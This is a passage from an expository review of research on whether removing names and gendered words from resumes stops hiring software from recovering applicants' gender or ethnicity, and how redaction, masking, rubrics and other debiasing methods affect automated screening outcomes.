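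Some of the words that revealed applicants' gender, such as "brother", "mom" and "lady", had simply been left off the list. The list included "fraternity" and "sorority" but not the Greek letters in their names, so "psi", "chi" and "tau" still pointed to men and "gamma", "omega" and "zeta" to women. "Eagle" and "scout" also pointed to men, probably because of Eagle Scout, the top rank in the Boy Scouts of America. "Grace" and "Hopper" pointed to women, and a large conference for women in computing is named after the computer scientist Grace Hopper.

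Someone could add all of these to a list. It would be harder to justify adding "forklift" and "safely", which pointed to men, or "receptionist" and "collaboratively", which pointed to women. "Forklift" and "receptionist" describe work that an applicant has done.

Stereotypes are a poor guide to which words predict gender. In an Emory University interview, *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, Parasurama says that an algorithm would probably class "married" as feminine, yet in these resumes it was more common among men. References to parenthood were also among the best predictors that an applicant was a man. He suggests that employers tend to see fathers as more responsible and mothers as less reliable, so women have a reason to leave their children out. *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2022)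 concludes that the words that predict gender go well beyond those people think of as masculine or feminine. A dictionary of agentic and communal words would miss most of them.

### Deleting 40,000 more words

Parasurama and Sedoc's further deletions, which began with the words that most influenced BigBird's guesses, lowered the AUC only gradually.

| Further words deleted | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
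| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

Deleting the 100 words that most revealed gender lowered the classifier's AUC by only 0.01, and a list of 100 words is about as long as a person could compile and check by hand. Removing gender associations from word embeddings did no better, lowering a weaker classifier's AUC from 0.68 to 0.67 in a separate test.

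Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second BigBird model to predict from a resume and the details of a job whether the applicant would get a callback. They ran it on the same stripped resumes to measure how much the deletions hurt its predictions. The predictions got worse only after the AUC for gender had fallen to about 0.7, which happened somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 deletions.

On these figures, an employer could delete about 10,000 words without harming its screening software, but the software could still predict gender fairly well. Some of the accuracy lost when more words are deleted may reflect bias in the recruiters' past decisions, which the model had to predict. If those recruiters favoured men, a model that can't detect gender will predict their decisions less accurately even if it is just as good at finding qualified people.

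### The classifier that wasn't retrained

The last table probably makes deletion look more effective than it is, because Parasurama and Sedoc trained BigBird only once, on resumes without names, gendered words and hobbies. For each later step, they deleted words only from the test resumes and ran the same classifier again.

Suppose the classifier relies on "ballet", and "choreography" often appears in the same resumes. While "ballet" is there, "choreography" adds little information. If a researcher deletes "ballet" from only the test resumes, the AUC falls. If the researcher also deletes it from the training resumes and retrains the classifier, the classifier can learn to use "choreography" instead, and much of the loss may disappear. The true AUC after 40,000 deletions could therefore be well above 0.54. Nobody has published the retrained figure for these resumes, so the size of the error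 is unknown.

Whether this matters to an employer depends on how its screening software was trained. If the vendor trained it on ordinary resumes and the employer feeds it redacted ones, the conditions match BigBird's, and the published figures are a fair guide. If the vendor trains it on redacted resumes, it can learn whatever proxies for gender remain.

Deletion may also harm screening less than reported. Parasurama and Sedoc apparently didn't retrain the screening model either, and a retrained one might have found other evidence of an applicant's skills. It is therefore unclear how much can be deleted before screening suffers, and how much gender information is left at that point.

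### How weak cues add up

Words like "safely" and "collaboratively" say almost nothing about any one applicant, but a resume contains hundreds of words. Imagine that each of a resume's cues points to the right gender 55% of the time, that the cues are independent of each other, and that a program simply goes with the majority. The chance that the majority is right is the chance of getting more than *n*/2 heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time:

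| Number of cues | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 51 | 76% |
| 101 | 84% |

Each cue alone predicts gender barely better than chance, but a program that combines 101 of them is right 84% of the time. Deleting 50 of the cues lowers its accuracy only to 76%. An employer would have to delete all but one to lower it to 55%.

Real cues aren't independent. Someone who mentions ballet is more likely to mention choreography, so the second word adds less information than it does in the calculation, and accuracy rises more slowly as cues accumulate. But this overlap also makes deletion less effective, because the remaining words partly repeat the information in the deleted ones.

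*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) shows directly how clues to gender accumulate in a resume. The researchers added invented personal details to resumes for jobs in Singapore and asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to guess each applicant's gender. They scored the guesses with the F1 measure, which combines how many men and women a classifier finds with how often its guesses are right. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here. The model scored 0.474 when languages were the only personal details. Its score rose to 0.774 when the researchers added activities such as a robotics club, to 0.861 with volunteering, and to 0.980 with hobbies such as baking pastries.

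Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so each one was a stronger clue than most words in a real resume. That may also be why human readers did nearly as well as the software, with an F1 of 0.96 once they could see everything.

A small test on real resumes suggests that clues to gender are also spread over several kinds of words there. In the master's thesis *Invisible Signals*, Buyreu Real (2025) used 817 resumes donated by job seekers and workers in Europe, and retrained a classifier after removing each kind of word.

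| Words the classifier could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All kinds | 70% |
| All except occupation words | 59% |
| Only occupation words | 73% |
| Only proper names other than places | 62% |
| Only skill words | 60% |

Since 52% of the resumes came from women, always guessing "woman" would be right about that often. Buyreu Real reports the best of at least ten training runs for each row, which makes the figures somewhat too high, and differences of a few points mean little with so few resumes. Still, occupation words clearly mattered most. They include job titles and fields of study, which a recruiter can hardly do without.

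### German resumes from identical profiles

Real resumes can reveal gender through both what people have done and how they describe it. Leininger and colleagues eliminated differences in experience by having language models write resumes for men and women with the same background.

The study used 30 anonymous profiles drawn at random from a German job-matching company. Each was a set of answers to a questionnaire about skills, experience and preferences. It combined each one with 40 invented applicants, all aged 40: ten men and ten women with German names, and ten men and ten women with Turkish names. Men and women shared surnames, so there was a Fabian Kern and a Britta Kern. The models had to write a one-page resume for each combination and fill any gaps with realistic details, which gave 1,200 resumes per model. Because the profiles were the same for everyone, any consistent difference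 between the men's and women's resumes had to come from how the model responded to the name.

Leininger and colleagues then deleted the names and personal details and used rules to neutralise gendered job titles. They trained a simple word-based classifier on the redacted text, so their test doesn't have the retraining problem. They averaged the results over 30 runs. In each run, they set aside all the resumes from a fifth of the profiles for testing, so the classifier couldn't do well by recognising a profile.

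| Model that wrote the resumes | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity | Average number of words used to guess gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 | 0.499 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 | 11.0 |

The first two scores for gender are higher than any Parasurama and Sedoc found, even though the applicants had identical backgrounds. The classifier needed only about five to seven words to reach them.

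The most important word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral term for a specialist. All three models used it more for women, and the classifier selected it in all 30 runs. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use a gendered word instead. To hide gender, the redaction rule replaced both "Fachmann" (a male specialist) and "Fachfrau" (a female one) with "Fach-mann/-frau". But because the model usually called women "Fachkraft", the merged form suggested that the applicant was a man. In resumes for men, Gemini tended to use "Profi" (a professional), which is also neutral.

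Adding "Fachkraft" to the rule, so that all three words became one, would remove this clue. A short list could work much better here than on the American resumes, where thousands of words each revealed a little. But it is hard to know which words to list. No reader would think of "Fachkraft" as feminine, and counts of agentic and communal words did not reveal the leakage. An employer would need a set of resumes with known genders to find such words, and might need another whenever applicants switched to a new model.

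The experiment is weak evidence of how much leakage today's AI-written resumes contain, because the models are small or old by late 2026 standards and most applicants probably give a model an existing resume to improve, not a questionnaire. Larger models didn't consistently leak more. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the AUC was 0.683 for the smallest, 0.754 for the middle one and 0.686 for the largest. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt, which would stop a model from tailoring its words to the name.

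The ethnicity result shows only that these models wrote in much the same way for Fabian Kern and Emre Eren when the two had the same profile. Real applicants with Turkish backgrounds may list Turkish as a native language, a school in Ankara or work for a Turkish community group, and the design left out nearly all such differences. The classifier also ignored weak clues by design, and on average it used only two or three words to guess ethnicity.

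### Biographies and recommendation letters

An older test on biographies shows how accurately a language model can guess gender with more training data. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to guess gender from about 400,000 short professional biographies, and it was right 99% of the time. They then changed every first name to "Sam", replaced other explicit gender words using a dictionary, and trained the model again. It was still right 90% of the time. Guessing from occupation alone would be right only about 62% of the time across the 28 occupations in the biographies.

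Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, found a larger drop when they compared nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles with short biographies. Removing explicit gender words lowered accuracy from between 97% and 99.5% to between 75% and 80%. Half the profiles were of men and half of women, so chance was 50%. After redaction, OpenAI's larger embedding model scored highest and fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed meaning, scored lowest.

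Recommendation letters seem to leak much less information about gender. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme. They masked the names and changed every masculine word, including pronouns, to its feminine counterpart. Their best classifier, DistilBERT, still guessed the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. They then masked the words that had most influenced the classifiers, such as "delightful" and "children" for women and "military" and "humble" for men. After retraining, accuracy was 60%.

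Because 69% of the letters were for men, a program that always guessed "man" would have been right more often than DistilBERT, whose 63% accuracy Alexander and colleagues describe as well above chance. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of women and the share of men that the classifier gets right, is a better measure here because it is 50% for any program that ignores the text. DistilBERT identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, so its balanced accuracy was about 57%.

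| Classifier | Accuracy before masking | Accuracy after masking | Balanced accuracy before masking | Balanced accuracy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 63% | 60% | 57% | 56% |
| RoBERTa | 61% | 59% | 55% | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 61% | 69% | 56% | 50% |

Accuracy alone can be misleading. Llama 2's accuracy rose by eight points after masking because it no longer distinguished men from women and labeled almost everyone a man. The letters must still have contained some information about gender, since the other two classifiers detected it in letters masked the same way.

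With about 900 letters in the test set, DistilBERT's balanced accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.7 percentage points, so 57% is clearly above chance, but the drop to 56% could easily be random variation. Masking a few dozen words and retraining made no measurable difference for the two smaller classifiers, as one would expect if the remaining words also indicate gender.

The letters may reveal less about gender than resumes do because all the applicants were doctors seeking the same kind of post, and because someone else wrote about them. But the classifiers also had far fewer training texts than in the biography test, and could process only about the first 400 words of each letter. They might have identified gender more accurately with ten times as many letters.

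### From recoverable gender to biased decisions

The classifiers in these tests only had to guess gender, and a screening program may not use the same information. Parasurama and Sedoc point out that a biased result requires both a program that can tell men from women and something that teaches it to treat them differently, such as past decisions by biased recruiters. Leininger and colleagues likewise describe leakage as a precondition for bias, not as evidence of it.

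In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found that language models identified the intended ethnic background in 76% of resumes that contained no names and listed the same languages. Yet when the models scored the resumes for a job, any common difference between the minority and Anglo-Australian applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

Leakage does limit how large a gap a program can create from the text alone. Suppose it selects 30% of men and 20% of women. Anyone could use its choices to guess gender by calling everyone it selected a man and everyone else a woman. The guess would be right for 30% of the men and 80% of the women, a balanced accuracy of 55%. In general:

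balanced accuracy = 50% + half the gap in selection rates

A gap of ten percentage points is therefore possible only if someone could recover gender from the text with a balanced accuracy of at least 55%. For the letters, the balanced accuracy was 57%, so the gap could be as large as about 14 points.

This limit gives little protection when a program selects few people. If it selects 3% of men and 2% of women, the ratio between the rates is 0.67, the same as for 30% and 20%, and it fails the four-fifths rule. But guessing gender from the program's choices gives a balanced accuracy of only 50.5%, which few leakage tests could distinguish from chance. To find out whether its program selects women at a lower rate, an employer has to count the men and women it selects.

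An AUC also doesn't measure who would lose from the leakage. On his research page, Parasurama describes a later study of hiring records from technology firms, in which women whose resumes resembled men's were less likely to get a callback than other women with similar job-related characteristics. Measures based on word dictionaries underestimated the effect. If recruiters penalised these women because their resumes clashed with their names, hiding the names could help them, since the remaining clues would suggest they were men.

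## Effects of redaction on automated screening and ranking

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people who knew about it. The team made 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from resumes Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

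By 2015, the team had realised that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down resumes containing "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon's engineers edited the models to be neutral to particular terms, which is much like redacting the terms. They couldn't guarantee that the models wouldn't find other ways of sorting applicants that disadvantaged women, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Nobody has published the ratings from before and after the edit, so we can't tell from this case how much bias was left.

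### How a model rebuilds a penalty

An invented example shows why the engineers had reason to worry:

1. Recruiters rate 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified. They give every man 7 out of 10 and every woman 5.
2. A developer deletes names, pronouns and "women's" from the resumes, then trains a model to predict the ratings from the remaining text.
3. Netball appears on the resumes of 40 women and 10 men. The average past rating is 5.4 for these 50 people and 6.2 for the other 150.
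4. The model learns to predict 5.4 for resumes that mention netball and 6.2 for the rest. Women now average 5.88 and men 6.12.

Deleting the explicit words reduces the gap from 2 points to 0.24. Part of the penalty remains because the model now marks down applicants who play netball, which has nothing to do with the job. This also lowers the scores of the ten men who play it. Adding "netball" to the list wouldn't solve the problem, since a retrained model can use other clues. The more accurately the remaining words together predict gender, the closer the gap gets to the original 2 points.

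The model's predictions in this example follow a simple formula:

predicted rating = fair rating − penalty × probability that the applicant is a woman

For someone who mentions netball, the probability is 40/50, so the prediction is 7 − (2 × 0.8) = 5.4. Isley, Gaebler and Goel prove a more general version in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They show that if the bias in past ratings depends only on the applicant's gender, redaction reduces the inherited penalty only as far as it makes gender harder to guess.

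The same study offers another explanation for what happened at Amazon. Even if past decisions were fair, a model may penalise the word "women's" when the resumes leave out something that matters for the job and is more common among men. The model then uses the word as a proxy for the missing information. Deleting it would stop the penalty on that word but wouldn't supply that information.

### Adding a bias of known size

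Employers rarely know how biased their past decisions were, which makes it hard to test whether redaction removes the bias. Isley et al. therefore added the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers, and treated those scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same average amount, up to 2.5 points each way, and trained models to predict the altered scores. They measured the result by assuming that the top 20% of applicants by predicted score would be admitted.

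When the models used embeddings of the full text, their predictions reproduced nearly all the added bias. Changing an application to present the applicant as a man instead of a woman raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91 on average, so by the formula, about 91% of the added gap should reappear in the predictions. At the largest bias the researchers tested, almost no women were left in the top 20%.

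| What the model used | AUC for guessing gender |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the full text | 0.996 |
| Embeddings of the redacted text | 0.813 |
| Scores on a rubric of 396 items | 0.617 |

A language model had thoroughly redacted the text, replacing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and gendered organisations with neutral wording. Gender was still fairly easy to guess, so a model trained on biased scores could reproduce part of the bias.

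In a common kind of audit, the auditor changes the name and pronouns on an application and checks whether the score changes. Redaction removes those details before scoring, so both versions become the same document and must get the same score. The system would therefore pass the audit even if it marked down every applicant who plays netball, a sport played mostly by women.

The researchers proposed using a list of permitted evidence instead of redaction. They worked with admissions staff to define 396 items, such as grades in particular courses and years of work in different sectors, and had a language model extract them from each application. Models trained on these items showed almost no bias in the swap test. They also admitted the most balanced classes, with the highest original scores, of all the methods compared.

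The rubric started from the officers' own scoring guide, so its items were bound to predict the original scores well. Employers may find the method harder to copy because 335 of the items came from university transcripts and only eight from resumes.

Models that used the full text predicted the altered scores better than the rubric models did, but the original scores worse. An employer that picks screening software by how well it matches past decisions could therefore choose the more biased product.

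### Two earlier tests

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise people's occupations from online biographies, with and without names and pronouns. They measured the gender gap in *true positive rates*, for example the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons whom the classifier recognised as surgeons. These gaps tended to follow the existing gender balance of each occupation, and some remained after the names and pronouns were removed.

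If a classifier identifies men more reliably than women, it can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose a recruiter uses one to search profiles that include those of 80 male and 20 female surgeons. If it correctly identifies 75% of the men and 60% of the women, the recruiter sees 60 men and 12 women, and women's share falls from 20% to 17%.

Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, tested deletion on recruitment data from a Dutch media company. They trained word embeddings on 12 million vacancies and used them to represent about 900,000 resumes, which already had names and contact details removed. They then compared two ways of removing gender:

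- **Word substitution:** They replaced "she" and "he" with "they", "woman" and "man" with "person", and so on, and trained new embeddings on the altered text.
- **Adversarial training:** One neural network produced a new representation of each text, while another tried to guess the job seeker's gender from it. The training pushed the first network towards representations that hid gender but still showed which industries the person was interested in.

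To see whether this affected pay, they matched 10,000 resumes to the most similar of 23,501 vacancies with known salaries.

| Representation | AUC for gender | Mean hourly pay, women | Mean hourly pay, men | Estimated yearly gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | €25.28 | €26.09 | €1,680 |
| Word substitution | 0.93 | €25.19 | €26.14 | €1,900 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 | €27.06 | €27.15 | €180 |

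Substituting words did not help. The yearly gap grew by €220, though a change that small could be due to chance. Rus and colleagues suggest that their list may have been too short, but doubt that anyone could write a complete one.

Adversarial training did much better on average pay, but the €180 gap is a rough estimate. With about 5,000 resumes from each gender, the data are consistent with a gap of up to about €1,000 in men's favour. The gap between median salaries, which a few highly paid jobs can't distort, was 22 cents an hour before adversarial training and 33 cents after. The method may therefore have changed matches mainly at the top of the pay scale.

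Adversarial training also removed useful information. A classifier trained on the original representations found 37% of the industries job seekers had said they were interested in, compared with 21% after adversarial training. Average recommended pay rose for both men and women, but nobody checked whether the better-paid jobs suited them.

### Tests in which masking balanced the shortlist

Masking words worked much better in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025), which used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles. Each profile has a short biography from the *Bias in Bios* collection and seven ratings for things like education, experience and languages. A formula turns the ratings and the applicant's sector into a fair score, and a second set of scores puts women at a disadvantage.

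Peña and colleagues trained a model on the biased scores and used a technique called *integrated gradients* to find the words that most influenced its predictions. From these, they picked 30 words for each combination of gender and sector, replaced them and all names with a mask, and trained the model again. The words included "husband", "children" and "family", as well as "psychology" and "engineering". They then compared the 500 applicants with the highest predicted scores. These are the results with the language model BERT:

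| Training | Women on the shortlist | Share of the true top candidates found |
|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 51.4% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 45.8% | 83.0% |

Masking raised the ratio of women's to men's shares from 0.44 to 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold. The model also found more of the best candidates, because the bias had kept qualified women off the shortlist. RoBERTa, a related model, gave similar results.

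These numbers seem to conflict with Parasurama and Sedoc's finding that gender remained fairly easy to guess after thousands of deletions. A likely reason is that the FairCVdb biographies are short, so masking a few hundred words can remove most of the clues. The qualifications are also stored separately from the text. Masking "engineering" does little harm to the model's performance when its input still includes a rating for education, but on an ordinary resume it might hide the applicant's degree. Choosing the words also required knowing each applicant's gender.

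In her bachelor's thesis, *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, Petkova (2025) used the same profiles but a method closer to a fixed list. She removed names, titles and pronouns and replaced terms such as "fireman" and "mother" with neutral ones. To smooth out differences in writing style, she then used Google Translate to turn each biography into French and back. After the model was retrained on biased scores, women made up 44% of the top 100, compared with 23% before.

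Neither step required looking up an applicant's gender, so this is the best evidence here for a tool that an employer without gender records could use. The thesis doesn't report the two steps separately, so the list may account for only part of the effect. When Petkova tried the same approach for ethnicity, it made no significant difference, which she attributes to the biographies containing little information about ethnicity to begin with.

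### Language models and the details that remain

Many employers now give resumes to a general language model that wasn't trained on their past decisions. Such a model can't learn the bias in those decisions from the details that remain after redaction, but it may have its own associations with those details.

Tan and colleagues tested this with their Singapore resumes. For each of 100 real job ads, they had one plain resume and 40 copies with an added section of personal details suggesting a man or a woman from one of four groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. None of the resumes had a name, and each copy kept the same work history and qualifications. Eighteen language models judged the resumes in two ways.

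In the first test, a model chose between a copy and the plain resume. The win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. In the second, a model gave every resume a score out of 100, and the researchers counted how often at least one of a group's resumes tied for the top score for a job. The highest and lowest groups differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

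A gap of six percentage points matters here because groups received the top score only about 30% of the time on average. If one group gets the top score 33% of the time and another 27%, the ratio is 0.82, barely above four fifths. A model that ignored the added section would have given every group the top score for every job.

Chinese men ranked first most often in both tests, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank last. Gender mattered less than ethnicity. Men ranked above women in all four groups when the models gave scores, but Indian and Malay women ranked above the men in their groups in the head-to-head test.

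Languages were the main clue to ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash identified the ethnic group almost perfectly when languages were included (an F1 score of 0.97) and hardly at all when they were removed (0.13). In a separate test of four models, only the stated language varied, and the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often with each model. None of the jobs asked for a particular language, though a model might still have treated Mandarin as useful in Singapore.

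Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't help. The average gap rose slightly, to 7.2 points in both tests, although some models improved.

A tiny score difference, like those Chen and Xiao found in Australia, can decide who gets an interview if many applicants have nearly the same score and the employer interviews only those at the very top. The way of counting, along with the different resumes and models, may explain why these results seem to conflict with theirs.

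Deleting the added section from the resumes in this experiment would make all 41 versions identical, so no group could do better than another. This works because the researchers put every clue in that section, outside the work history. But real applicants would lose the chance to mention a language or years of volunteering that a recruiter might value.

Deleting the section from only some resumes could create a new problem, because having the section at all can affect the result. In the head-to-head test, the average model's win rate for resumes with the section was about ten points from 50%. A gazetteer that removes "mosque volunteering" but misses "Repair Kopitiam", a community repair event, would treat the two applicants differently.

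### Changing the job ad that the software reads

Ranking software compares resumes with a job ad, so coded words in the ad can also affect its results. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality*, Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues (2025) studied software that recommends ads to job seekers. They used 2,085 British job ads and, because real resumes are hard to get, biographies from 14 occupations. They renamed every man Bob and every woman Alice.

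To find biased words in the ads, they swapped the gender in each biography and measured which words in an ad contributed most to the change in ranking. For each occupation, they kept the top 20 words, each with a bias weight. They then gave every ad a neutrality score:

neutrality = 1 − (sum of the bias weights of the listed words in the ad / number of listed words in the ad)

Repeated words count each time they appear. If an ad contains three listed words with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, its neutrality is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.7. Ads with no more than one listed word score 1.

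Kumar and colleagues took the ten ads that the software ranked highest for each person and reordered them by neutrality. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 using a standard measure that is higher when ads for the person's own occupation are near the top. The gap between men and women is the difference in their average scores.

| Method, with BERT | Ranking quality | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
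| No change | 0.812 | 0.117 |
| Balancing men and women in the training data | 0.798 | 0.126 |
| Training the model to prefer neutral ads | 0.744 | 0.124 |
| Reordering the top ten by neutrality | 0.870 | 0.065 |

Reordering nearly halved the gap, and a second model improved by a similar amount. The rankings also became more relevant, which is odd because the neutrality score doesn't depend on the job seeker. One possible reason is that neutrality differs between occupations, so sorting by it also happens to separate relevant ads from irrelevant ones. If so, the method might not work as well with other ads.

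Swapping a person's gender changed the quality of their ranking by 0.027 on average, much less than the 0.117 gap between men and women. Most of the gap therefore probably came from other differences between the men's and women's biographies, which deleting pronouns wouldn't have removed. The practical benefit is also limited, since everyone still sees the same ten ads in a different order.

In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to rewrite job ads so that a matching program would pick a more diverse set of candidates. One edit changed "maniacally focused on" to "dedicated to". For each job, they divided a group's rate of reaching the top ten by the rate for the most successful group, and averaged these ratios over all jobs.

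| Candidates | Women, original ads | Women, rewritten ads | Men, original ads | Men, rewritten ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News profiles | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Hiring platform | 0.618 | 0.668 | 0.634 | 0.587 |
| Biographies | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

On the hiring platform, women's ratio rose by 0.05, which is not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.069). Men's ratio fell by about as much, so women went from nearly level with men to ahead of them. The rewriting did not clearly benefit candidates from under-represented regions. On the biographies, it left women considerably worse off. Whether a given wording helps or hurts women may therefore depend on the pool of candidates.

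### Giving group-linked words less weight

Software can give a word less weight instead of deleting it. *Mitigating Demographic Bias in AI-based Resume Filtering* (Deshpande, Pan and Foulds, 2020) applies this approach to *tf-idf*, a common way of matching texts. Tf-idf gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a document and the fewer other documents contain it. Words like "China" can get a high weight because they appear mostly in resumes from one country.

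Their method, fair tf-idf, calculates a ratio for each word:

ratio = share of resumes containing the word in the group that uses it least / share in the group that uses it most

If a word appears in 5 of 45 Malaysian resumes, 10 of 45 Indian ones and 20 of 45 Chinese ones, the ratio of its lowest count to its highest is 5/20, or 0.25. The simplest version of the method multiplies the word's weight by this ratio. A refined version uses a cut-off that amounts to a deletion list learned from the data, because words with a ratio above about 0.6 keep nearly all their weight and the rest lose nearly all of it.

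Deshpande and colleagues tested the methods on 135 resumes for finance jobs in Singapore, 45 from each of three countries, and picked the best five for each of nine ads. They also tried picking the same number from each country, which constrains the outcome directly.

| Method | China | India | Malaysia | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tf-idf | 5 | 19 | 21 | 90% |
| Fair tf-idf with a cut-off | 12 | 14 | 19 | 87% |
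| Equal numbers from each country | 15 | 15 | 15 | 77% |

Fair tf-idf more than doubled the number of Chinese applicants picked. The published fairness ratio is 0.92, but dividing the lowest count by the highest gives 12/19, or 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule. The 87% accuracy comes from a different cut-off than the counts, so the table doesn't show a single version with both results.

Picking equal numbers from each group gave perfect balance but the least accurate matches. However, the difference from ordinary tf-idf was about six people out of only 45 picks, and the annotators who judged the matches agreed only moderately.

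Down-weighting, like deletion, can discard words that name real qualifications. An accounting certificate that only Indian institutions award would have a ratio of zero, so the simple version would ignore it.

### Erasing information without labels

Erasure methods change the numbers that represent a text without changing its words. Developers usually need to know people's gender or ethnicity to identify which parts of the representation to remove. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, instead used what people write about themselves.

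They tested the idea on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, where a model had to predict whether users would find an answer helpful. Many users have an "About me" text that mentions their job, education or home town. The method has three steps:

1. Represent each answer as a vector *x* and its author's self-description as a vector *h*.
2. Calculate how every part of *x* varies with every part of *h* across all the examples, and find the 50 directions in *x* with the strongest link.
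3. Remove those directions from every *x*, so that the model can no longer use them.

If *U* is a matrix containing the 50 directions, the last step is:

new *x* = *x* − *UU*ᵀ*x*

The researchers used country and gender labels only to check the results. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the model's success in classifying answers varied between groups.

| Groups and website | No erasure | Erasure with labels | Erasure with self-descriptions |
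|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender, Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

For country, the method did very well on Stack Overflow and lowered accuracy by only about two points. For gender, it did little to reduce large gaps and slightly widened the smallest one. It also removed more directions than the version with labels, which may explain some of its advantage.

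Erasing directions like this doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that a nonlinear model can often still recover what a linear method was meant to remove.

The bigger obstacle for hiring is that self-descriptions contain qualifications. The helpfulness of an answer about programming doesn't depend on its author's degree, so Shao and colleagues could remove anything linked to the author's background. Doing the same with resumes and personal statements would remove much of what an employer needs to know.

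### What data each method needs

| Method | Group records needed to build it | Group records needed for each new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word list | No | No |
| Erasure with self-descriptions | No | No |
| Rubric | No | No |
| Masking words chosen from biased predictions | Yes | No |
| Fair tf-idf | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No |
| Equal or proportional numbers from each group | No | Yes |

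Masking, fair tf-idf and adversarial training could use someone else's records, as other learned lists do, but an employer would still need its own records to check the results of any method. Setting the number picked from each group requires the employer to know every applicant's group when it decides, and is also the method most likely to be unlawful. Isley and his co-authors warn that even removing all gender information from a representation might count as illegal balancing in the United States.

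Their reasoning also implies that erasing gender completely can be unfair to women. If a representation contains no information about gender, women's share of those selected must on average equal their share of applicants, even if they are half of the applicants but more than half of the best ones. In the admissions data, models with gender erased from the embeddings selected people with lower original scores than the rubric models did.

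### Words that are both clues and qualifications

Redaction is most useful for words that reveal a person's group but are irrelevant to the job, such as a name, a pronoun or "husband". The benefit depends on how much the remaining text reveals about that group. It can be large for a short biography with the qualifications listed separately, and close to zero for a long document in which hundreds of other words also indicate the group.

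It is hard to decide whether to redact words that indicate both an applicant's gender and their qualifications. Isley and his co-authors give the example of public service, which may be more common among female applicants and is a good qualification for a degree in public policy. If past scorers were biased against women, a model trained on their scores may give public service too little credit. Deleting mentions of it would stop the model from using it as a clue to gender, but the women who had done it would then get no credit for it.

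A model can still give the wrong weight to an item that the rubric keeps. The researchers tested a similar case by altering the scores to favour applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models passed the swap test and still admitted more balanced classes than the models that used the full text. But the quality of those classes fell as the bias grew, because the rubric included degree subject and the models learned to overvalue it.

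## Trials of anonymous applications with human recruiters

Employers run resumes through a word list so that recruiters can judge applicants without knowing which groups they belong to. Since 2004, several governments and cities have tried to do this by other means. Either staff removed names and personal details from applications, or applicants filled in a form that didn't ask for them. Recruiters saw the full file only after choosing whom to interview. These trials usually hid at least as much as a word list would, so they are the best evidence on what recruiters do once the explicit signals are gone, although some proxies remained in the text.

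### The French trial

Between 2009 and 2011, the French public employment service, Pôle emploi, ran the most rigorous trial. It asked firms with vacancies whether they would accept anonymous resumes, then randomly assigned those that agreed to receive either ordinary resumes or copies without the personal details at the top. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports a sample of 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates.

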